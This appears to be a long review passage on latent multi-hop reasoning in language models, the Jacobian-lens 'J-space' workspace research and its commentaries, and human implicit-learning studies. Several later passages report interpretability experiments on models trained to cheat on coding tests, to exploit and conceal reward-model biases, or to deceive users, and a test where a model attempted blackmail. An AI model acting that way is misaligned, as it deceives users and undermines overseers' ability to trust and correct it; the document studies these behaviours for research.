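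Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a more exact explanation. In August 2026 they reported on a small transformer with eight layers, which they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data stated every fact by itself. It also contained two-hop questions, but these used only 95 percent of the facts, so the model had practiced combining some facts and not others. The researchers then tested it on new two-hop questions, and also tested a looped version, which runs the same four layers twice:

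| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect | 100% |
| Not practiced | Practiced | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use an unpracticed fact for the first hop but not for the second. If pretraining gives models practice in using real facts for the second hop, that would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine an invented first fact with a real second one, but not two invented facts.

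Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause with activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one forward pass with one from another. They replaced the layer 5 state that seemed to represent the bridge entity with a state for the same entity from an unrelated fact. If the model has one general representation of the entity, it should still answer correctly. Early in training it usually didn't, but the success rate rose at about the same time as accuracy on new two-hop questions. When the researchers added random noise to the original state instead, performance dropped, so the model depended on that state.

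The model therefore completed the first hop but had trouble with the second. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to retrieve the second fact, starting from the bridge entity. They can do this only for facts they have been trained to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a single linear operation to predict the final activations from those in layer 5. This worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to retrieve the second fact.

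The looped model avoids the problem because the layers that store the facts run again after it has found the bridge entity. Its results also support Balesni and colleagues' idea about inputs and outputs. In the standard model, the state for the bridge entity in layer 5 had almost no similarity to the state that the entity's own name produces in layer 1, but in the looped model their cosine similarity was 0.81. Once the two forms resembled each other, the model could use a fact in the second hop that it had learned only in isolation.

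Large pretrained models seem less limited than this small one, since Feng and colleagues' OLMo model could to some extent use a new fact as the second step.

### Replacing the bridge entity

Zhang and colleagues kept the bridge entity the same and checked that the answer stayed the same. A stronger test of causal use is to replace the bridge entity with a different one and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

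The token hypothesis predicts this result. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a fixed link from Dallas to Austin can't have determined the answer alone. But such a link may still exist. Balesni and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside two-hop ones. Dallas, Texas and Austin also appear together in many documents, so the example provides little evidence about how well the model would combine facts it had never seen together.

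### Answers that appear before the bridge

If models work through a question one hop at a time, the bridge entities should become decodable in order, with the answer last. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) on questions with up to four hops, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. For two-hop questions, the order was as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first became decodable around layer 5 on average, and the answer around layer 10.

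With four hops, the final answer could appear before the first bridge entity. In Llama 3, the answer became decodable at the last token around layer 4, while the bridge entity became decodable at the subject of the question around layer 6. Strict hop-by-hop computation can't produce this order, because it needs the bridge entity to find the answer. The pattern was less clear in GPT-J, where the answer still appeared later on average than the first bridge entity.

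Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many things related to the question at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. The early signal, which they compare to intuition, may well be a shortcut of the kind Yang and colleagues screened out, since Liu and colleagues did not limit their questions to terms that never appear together. Also, even if an answer can be decoded in layer 4, the model's final answer may not come from it.

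To see whether the early signal matters, the researchers ran each question normally and then again with random noise added to its subject. They copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell:

effect = P(normal) − P(with the noisy activation)

In GPT-J, adding noise to the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than adding it at the subject, especially in questions with more hops. In Llama 3, the better model, noise at the last few tokens did much less damage than noise at the subject. So a weaker model may rely more on early associations when a question is hard. Adding noise can show that a state matters but, unlike exchanging Texas for California, it can't show which entity the state represents.

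These results are consistent with the evidence on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity became decodable first. They suggest that a model can follow several routes at once, and that the order in which entities become decodable doesn't reliably show which route produced the answer. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed their knowledge of the first fact.

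### Intermediate results in meaningless text

Filler tokens make it easier to see the steps separately, because the model can spread its computation over many positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" rose from 54 to 72 percent. On questions about the spelling of a name the model first had to recall, such as the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, India, its accuracy rose from 61 to 70 percent. Dots worked about as well as numbers or letters in their usual order, but scrambled sequences helped less.

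Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate results from the activations at the dots. In the questions about letters, the bridge entity, such as the capital, was among the top two decoded words for 67 percent of the questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

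The researchers then tested whether the model used the information they had decoded. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the information that later tokens received from the dots in one question with that from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. In questions with two facts, replacing the information from only the 12 positions where the first number was most often decodable had 93 percent of the effect of replacing it for all the dots. Replacing it for the other 41 positions had little effect.

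So the positions where a fact was decodable were also the ones that influenced the answer. But the model gave the other question's answer outright only 13 percent of the time. The original question was still in the prompt, so the model could presumably work out part of the answer from it.

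## Whether the intermediate contents are available for report

An intermediate result can guide a model's answer even if the model can't put that result into words. Many human brain processes are like this. For example, the brain constantly adjusts a person's posture, but the person can't describe the calculations. Researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the answer changed to match. This showed that the model used the intermediate result, but not that it could report it.

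Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains the difference by how widely information spreads. The brain has many specialized processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work mostly in parallel and in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Speech is one of them, so the person can report the information. The workspace has limited capacity, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

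In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word. They then tested whether the model also uses those states to reason.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose *h* is the activation vector at one token in layer ℓ. A small change to *h* spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes this effect. In any single text, it partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

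J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm[J_ℓ h])

Norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

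The logit lens uses the same formula without J_ℓ. It treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were already in the final layer's format, which works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of format, but it still finds little readable content in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token.

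Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the activations built by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

The method selects directions by their effect on the output, so they should be related to what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced that vector with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. To test whether other parts of the activations could also change the report, they calculated a vector for each concept from the model's activations when someone asks about it, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space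 part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the question. The model named lightning when it described the thought, but not earlier in its reply, so a J-lens vector doesn't simply force the model to say its word.

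### Swapping an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the spider from its webs and then retrieve its number of legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

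Swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer (the number), which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it resembles the vector for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split these vectors too, and tested each part on 90 questions:

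| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder accounted for at least 85 percent of the variance, but most of its effect disappeared when it could no longer change the J-space. So the part of the activations that makes a concept reportable is also the part that most affects the answer. This is good evidence for the token hypothesis, the view that a state representing the stored content leads to the answer. These tests measured the model's answers, but the model wasn't asked to name the animal afterwards. Separate experiments on sports and inserted thoughts suggest that it could have.

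If many processes can use the same content, replacing it should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France and replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new vector in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

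Most failures occurred when the original concept's vector was only weakly present to begin with. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not align with the vector for the number's name. In either case, a success rate of about half means the model may use routes that the lens misses.

### What continues without the J-space

Much of what a model does with a piece of information doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped the vector for that language with the one for another. They also used 11 passages with lines of a fixed width, and replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. The table shows one example of each kind:

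| Information | Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is in Spanish | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| | Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| | Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |
| A line has 46 characters | Give the number | 46 | 65 |
| | Give the first letter of the number | F | S |
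| | Continue with lines of the same width | Correct width | Correct width |

The lens showed "Spanish" in all four language tasks, including the two where swapping it made no difference. In those two, the information was decodable but not used in that form. In the last task, the lens showed no numbers, but the model still broke its lines in the right place, so something in its activations must have tracked the width. The numbers appeared in the J-space only when the question required them.

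To see what a model can do without the J-space, the researchers suppressed its strongest contents by removing the top ten J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say so that it could still answer. Sonnet 4.5 still judged sentiment and grammar, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On grade-school mathematics, suppression did much less damage when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to carry them in its activations.

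Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the detailed results are more mixed. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge, but its performance fell below Haiku's level on some tasks, including TriviaQA, in which it has to produce the answer itself. A multiple-choice question already contains the right answer, so it may test recognition more than recall. Trivia questions also often describe their subject without naming it, so some may need two steps.

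Giving the capital of France takes only one step, but swapping the country in the J-space still changed the answer. A model may be able to use a state in the J-space without needing it. The results support a difference of degree, in which two-step questions depend heavily on the J-space and many one-step questions can do without it.

### Facts and policies added by fine-tuning

If facts from fine-tuning behave like these facts from pretraining, the number of steps should also affect what is available for report in out-of-context reasoning. When a model answers as Latent AI's assistant, it has to get from Latent AI to Pangolin and then from Pangolin to German. An internal state representing Pangolin should then be available for report, and replacing it with the state for another chatbot should change the reply. When the prompt names Pangolin, the model might go straight from the name to German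 without the stored statement becoming available for report.

Choosing a language may also work differently from continuing in it. The model kept writing Spanish after the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space, so "German" might be necessary only for Pangolin's first few words. All of this is an inference, because the experiments with spiders and France used facts from pretraining.

This is hard to test in practice because the lens has vectors only for single tokens, and an invented name usually takes several. Gurnee and colleagues built a substitute, the template lens, from activations recorded just before a word would naturally appear. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, where the original lens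 would show the step before it.

Sutradhar and Roger applied the Jacobian lens to models with false facts implanted by fine-tuning, but they looked for words such as "wrong" and not for the facts themselves. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained first on synthetic documents about specific ways to cheat on coding tests, and then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space at the start of the reply. These words already appeared after the training on documents, before the training on coding tasks. So training on documents alone can change what is in a model's J-space during an unrelated request.

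Marks and colleagues had trained another model to exploit the biases of the systems that score its replies and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when a user asked for 17 times 23. These words never appeared in a model without this training. Their constant presence resembles the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues added to every prompt. It doesn't show that the aim affected the arithmetic.

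A third experiment did test for an effect. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks from 10,000 prompts, interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection on ethical principles. They trained it only on the reflections, then gave it new tasks without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

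After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space before the model wrote its report. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25. In a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 vectors raised it to 0.23. That removal also made the original model worse, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the training.

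Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as a form of out-of-context reasoning, since the model applies reflections from training to tasks that don't contain them. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing a trained policy that works through reportable states. But a general concern for honesty is less specific than a fact about Pangolin, and none of the experiments replaced one implanted fact with another to see whether the model's conclusions changed to match.

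### What the commentators accepted

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote one. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the research.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. In 2017, Dehaene and other colleagues had proposed that a conscious machine would need to make information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets the first condition and shows early signs of the second. Their main objection to the draft they read was that it hadn't shown ignition, the sudden, widespread burst of activity that occurs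 in the brain about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that reaches awareness. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness may trigger ignition on one occasion but not on the next.

Gurnee and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which they blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, using sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This shows that the model settles on one interpretation. It is weaker evidence of a threshold for entering the workspace, since one of the two countries always enters. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested showing a model one image at different contrasts, which would test for a threshold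 more directly.

They also thought 25 active vectors was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the vectors were redundant. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, the lens also showed members of the category that the model hadn't read yet, so the model was probably representing the category as a whole.

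Another test shows that a model can need an intermediate content to withhold an answer even when it doesn't need that content to give the answer. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the vector for France from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to name a different country.

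Some of the differences that Dehaene and Naccache list can't be answered this way. A forward pass has no loops that keep a content active, although the sequence of layers and the model's own written text may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the missing loops and say they don't claim that the model reproduces the theory's whole architecture.

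Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these form one unified stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace connecting specialized modules, as the theory describes. They accept the weakest claim and see signs of the second but aren't convinced of it.

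Their doubt is that the lens selects vectors that have large effects on later text, which makes it less surprising that these vectors also have wide effects inside the network. Each vector could produce those effects through a separate mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues found some attention heads that copy J-space contents between tokens especially well, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the heads' scores are averages, and that each head might handle only a fragment of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they found no clearly separate modules and can't yet explain what makes a content enter the J-space.

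The weakest claim is enough for out-of-context reasoning. If a stored fact becomes a state that the model can both reason with and report, it matters little whether all such states belong to a single stream.

### Results in other models

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, wrote the third commentary. It includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the lens gives a useful but noisy view of it, but has no strong opinion on whether this resembles a global workspace.

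In the replication, swapping concepts weakly changed what Qwen reported, and tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

This last result matters most for stored knowledge. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, which was the main reason to think the model worked in two steps. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without identifying France. That would be closer to direct mapping than to a chain of two facts.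 The clearest evidence for reportable bridge entities therefore comes from Claude, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

Nanda is also wary of experiments in which a model writes a long reply after researchers have removed some of its vectors. The removal may just stop the model from producing certain words, which then changes everything it writes afterwards. Nanda makes this point about a test in which Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials after researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fictional", compared with none before. The same objection applies to the experiment with ethical reflections, since a model that can't easily produce the word "honest" may be less able to write a confession.

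Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process images as well as text. These models have an image encoder that turns patches of an image into vectors, and a language model that processes those vectors together with the question. Huang and Wang built one lens for the encoder and one for the language model. Both lenses use the same output vocabulary, so the word "bicycle" can appear in the readout of an image patch before the model has combined the image with any text. They averaged separately over image tokens, text tokens and formatting tokens because image tokens would otherwise have dominated the average.

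The question affected which concepts were readable in the language part of the model, and changing these concepts could redirect answers that needed several steps of reasoning. Representing a concept by a set of related tokens, not just its name, generally strengthened the effects, which supports the view that single-token vectors capture only part of a concept. During training, concepts became readable early, but models learned only later to bring up just those relevant to the question. The pattern held across several families of models. The results show that the method isn't limited to Claude or to text, but they provide little evidence about facts stored in the weights, because the contents came from images in the prompt.

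### Access and experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action, including speech. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Block argued that one might occur without the other even in people, for example when an experience fades before the person can report it. Daniel Dennett and Lionel Naccache are among those who think access is all there is to consciousness.

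The experiments on the J-space concern access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Butlin and colleagues think the results make experience in language models modestly more likely, but remain very uncertain. Global workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions that every human brain meets, such as having living cells or regulating a body. Dehaene and Naccache reply to this kind of doubt that the supposed mystery of experience will disappear once scientists can explain in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information.

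A model's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether its intermediate contents are available for report. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models, the models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a flat, mechanical style. Their descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space seems to help a model write about anyone's experience, including its own.

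## Comparison with unconscious influence in people

People also act on knowledge that they can't state. Most native speakers, for example, follow rules of grammar that they couldn't write down. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for picking up a pattern without being aware of it. Out-of-context reasoning looks similar, but the classic experiments on implicit learning tested only people, so comparing people with fine-tuned models means combining two literatures that developed separately.

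### Behavior that people can't explain

In Reber's experiment, each path from start to finish through a small network spelled out a string of letters, such as MTTV or VXVRXR. Participants memorized some of these strings and then judged whether new ones followed the same rules. They judged 79 percent of the 44 test strings correctly, well above chance, but couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the abstract grammar unconsciously.

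Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control a simulated system. In one version, participants set the size of a sugar factory's workforce to reach a production target. In another, they tried to make a computer "person" friendly by entering an attitude, such as polite. The computer answered with its own attitude, which depended on their entry and on its previous answer. Participants hit the target more often in the second block of 30 trials than in the first, but did no better on a questionnaire about how the system worked. Another group received a detailed explanation between the two blocks. Their questionnaire scores rose, but their control of the system did not improve.

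In masked priming, an experimenter flashes a word or shape, covers it almost immediately with another pattern, and then shows a target. People respond faster to the target when it matches the hidden item, even though they do little better than chance when asked to identify the hidden item.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and when asked directly, they denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own behavior no more accurately than an observer could, because both rely on general theories about why people do things.

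Source amnesia is different because the person can state the knowledge and has forgotten only where it came from. For example, someone who once heard a tone followed by an electric shock may forget that this happened but still know that the tone means a shock is coming.

### Asking about the right knowledge

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, don't count source amnesia as evidence of unconscious learning. The person knows what the tone predicts, so they may well have been aware of it while learning. An experimenter can show that learning was unconscious only if the person can report neither the episode nor the relationship they learned. Shanks and St. John set two conditions for accepting such a finding.

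Their information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the knowledge that actually guides the behavior. In experiments in the 1950s, participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. The participants began to produce more plurals, apparently without knowing why. But in 1961 Don Dulany found that they had consciously formed a hypothesis that they earned the "umhmm" by staying with one kind of thing. Someone who had just said "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also a plural. Asking these participants about plurals would not have revealed the hypothesis that guided their choice of words.

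The sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness that can detect all relevant conscious knowledge. A person who can't list the rules of a grammar may still recognize parts of them. If a task draws out faint conscious knowledge that an interview misses, that knowledge will seem unconscious.

Experiments on artificial grammar learning have trouble meeting either criterion. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) had some people study whole strings and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. Both groups judged new strings about equally well, although a list of pairs doesn't contain the grammar. People who had studied the strings easily rejected new strings containing a forbidden pair, but were much worse at rejecting strings with permitted pairs in a forbidden order. They could also recognize the pairs. Of 25 pairs they had seen, only three seemed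 less familiar to them than any new pair. So they may have relied on conscious knowledge of fragments, which questions about rules would not reveal.

In a 1991 study that illustrates the problem of sensitivity, Dienes and colleagues showed people the start of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test detected more knowledge than asking people to describe what they had learned, and it was even more sensitive than the grammar judgments that were supposed to reveal unconscious knowledge. Reber's side could reply that unconscious knowledge also helps people pick the right letter. Shanks and St. John admit that their reading assumes it doesn't, and that this assumption may be wrong. But they argue that if free description is the only acceptable test, nobody can rule out that the test is too weak.

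The best evidence that people learn rules comes from experiments in which they study strings of letters and then judge sequences of tones with the same structure. They do slightly better than untrained people, by about 5 percentage points in one study, and memory of letter pairs can't directly explain this. Shanks and St. John respond that participants may have noticed something simple that they could report, such as that the first two symbols always differ.

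They make a similar argument about Berry and Broadbent's results. People may have learned what to do in particular situations without learning the equation behind the system, so an explanation of the equation would improve their answers about it without helping them do the task. Dienes and Berry (1997) say more cautiously that people could not describe freely to others how to make the decisions. That leaves open what people could report under better questioning.

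### The cause nearest to the choice

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks extended this criticism to research on decisions. They require a test of awareness to be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. Relevance is the same as the information criterion, and immediacy means asking people during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. But asking during the decision can change the result. In a conditioning study that Shanks and St. John discuss, people seemed aware of 18 percent of the relationships when tested afterwards, but of 77 percent when the experimenters had also questioned them during learning.

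Newell and Shanks think the researchers in the stocking study asked shoppers about the wrong cause. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the later pair unless it seemed worse, they would always end up choosing the pair on the far right, because the stockings were identical. They would still be judging quality, and position would matter only because it determined the order. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

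Newell and Shanks distinguish the proximal cause of a decision, which triggers it, from distal causes further back in the chain. A diner may order spinach because they believe it is healthy, but have forgotten that their mother told them so. Since the diner can report the belief, Newell and Shanks don't count the mother's advice as an unconscious influence on the order.

The same distinction between distal and proximal causes matters for a stored fact. Suppose a model has learned that City 50337 is Paris and answers "France" when asked for the country. If training has already linked the code name directly to France, the fact about Paris is at most a distal cause, and a model that doesn't mention it has left out nothing that guided the answer. If the forward pass first represents Paris and then uses it, Paris is a proximal cause, and whether its influence is unconscious depends on whether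 the model could report it. An experimenter therefore has to know how the model reached the answer before concluding much from a failure to report Paris.

### Weak reports and small effects

Many claims about unconscious learning are based on tests that found no awareness, but small experiments often miss real effects. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined 73 studies of contextual cueing, in which people look for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements recur, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in those, but afterwards they often seem unable to recognize them.

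Of the 181 tests of awareness in these studies, 21.5 percent found significant awareness, when at most about 5 percent would have done so by chance if nobody was aware of anything. Among the 96 tests with enough published detail, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The tests that were not significant on their own still averaged 0.16. Selective publication usually makes positive results more common in weaker experiments, but here they were more common in tests with more trials. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that people's learning in these experiments was conscious. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an average, since some awareness in a group doesn't show that awareness produced all of the faster searching.

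Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, identify a further problem, which also affects masked priming. Researchers often compare a clear difference in average response time with a recognition score near chance, and infer that the response times reflect better knowledge. But the two measures are on different scales. Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, and individual weights have a standard deviation of about 400 grams. The difference in standard deviations is

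d′ = 100 / 400 = 0.25

In a sample of 400 baby boys and 400 baby girls, an average weight difference of 100 grams will be obvious, because the standard error of the difference is about 28 grams. But someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only 55 percent of the time, even with the best cutoff. Both results come from the same information, none of which is hidden from the person guessing.

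To compare search times and recognition fairly, on one scale, Meyen and colleagues guessed that each person's searches faster than the median involved repeated arrangements. They compared the accuracy of these guesses with the person's own recognition of the arrangements. None of the 20 studies they reanalyzed gave consistent evidence that search times contained more information than people's reports. Defenders of unconscious learning point to one large sample in which stronger cueing was correlated with weaker recognition. But Meyen and colleagues also found no advantage for search times when they looked at individual participants.

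### Replies to the critics

In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) accept the call for better tests but think the skepticism about unconscious processes goes too far. One of their objections is that an accurate report doesn't prove that the person was conscious of the reported knowledge when they chose, or that the knowledge caused the choice, because people may work out an explanation afterwards. Causal bypassing raises much the same problem for models' self-reports.

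In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede that this is hard to rule out. They suggest checking whether people's choices follow their reports more closely than their emotional reactions. They also argue that reportable states cause behavior. For example, a person who believes a switch controls the light will press it, and will stop if someone says the switch is disconnected. They argue that nobody has an equally clear case of an unreportable state whose removal would have changed what a person did.

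Other commentators thought the burden of proof should fall on those who deny unconscious influence, since every conscious thought must have unconscious causes in the brain. Shanks and Newell reply that consciousness belongs to whole people, so it makes no sense to ask whether one brain area's calculation of motion is conscious. Max Velmans gave the example of a sentence about garbage collectors who will "refuse to take the refuse", in which a reader has to stress "refuse" differently each time. Velmans thinks the reader must work out the stress unconsciously. Shanks and Newell say that readers notice themselves hesitating at the second "refuse". That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain how readers know which stress is right.

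The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a decision. Shanks and Newell exclude habits, such as a pianist's movements from note to note, because a habit doesn't involve weighing outcomes. If fluent grammar and piano playing fall outside the debate, much of what they say is compatible with the view that processes nobody can report play a large role.

### Degrees of explicit knowledge

Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner proposed in 1999 that knowledge can be explicit in some respects and implicit in others. When the word "butter" appears on a screen, a person might represent only the property of being that word, without representing that anything on the screen has it. They might also represent that the word on the screen is "butter", that this is a fact, and that they know it. The knowledge is fully explicit when they represent that they know it. On this account, a masked word may activate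 only the property, which could speed up a response to a related word but wouldn't let the person report having seen anything.

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) object that Dienes and Perner's theory leaves implicit knowledge with no causal role, because it explains every effect of knowledge by assuming a representation just explicit enough to produce that effect. Dienes and Perner deny that this follows and maintain that implicit knowledge has causal effects. The direct-mapping hypothesis raises the same issue, because it holds that a model can use a fact stored in its weights to produce an answer without any state that represents the fact.

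The scale is useful for describing models. A steering vector that favors caution on every prompt may represent something like the property of caution, without attributing it to anything. A vector that gives a code name the meaning of Paris comes closer to representing a fact about a city. To say "I know that City 50337 is Paris" on the basis of its own state, a model would also have to represent that it has this knowledge. Singh and colleagues require something similar for introspection in the strong sense. A model can produce the sentence without representing that it has the knowledge, so the wording alone doesn't show how explicit the knowledge is.

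### Where models resemble people and where they don't

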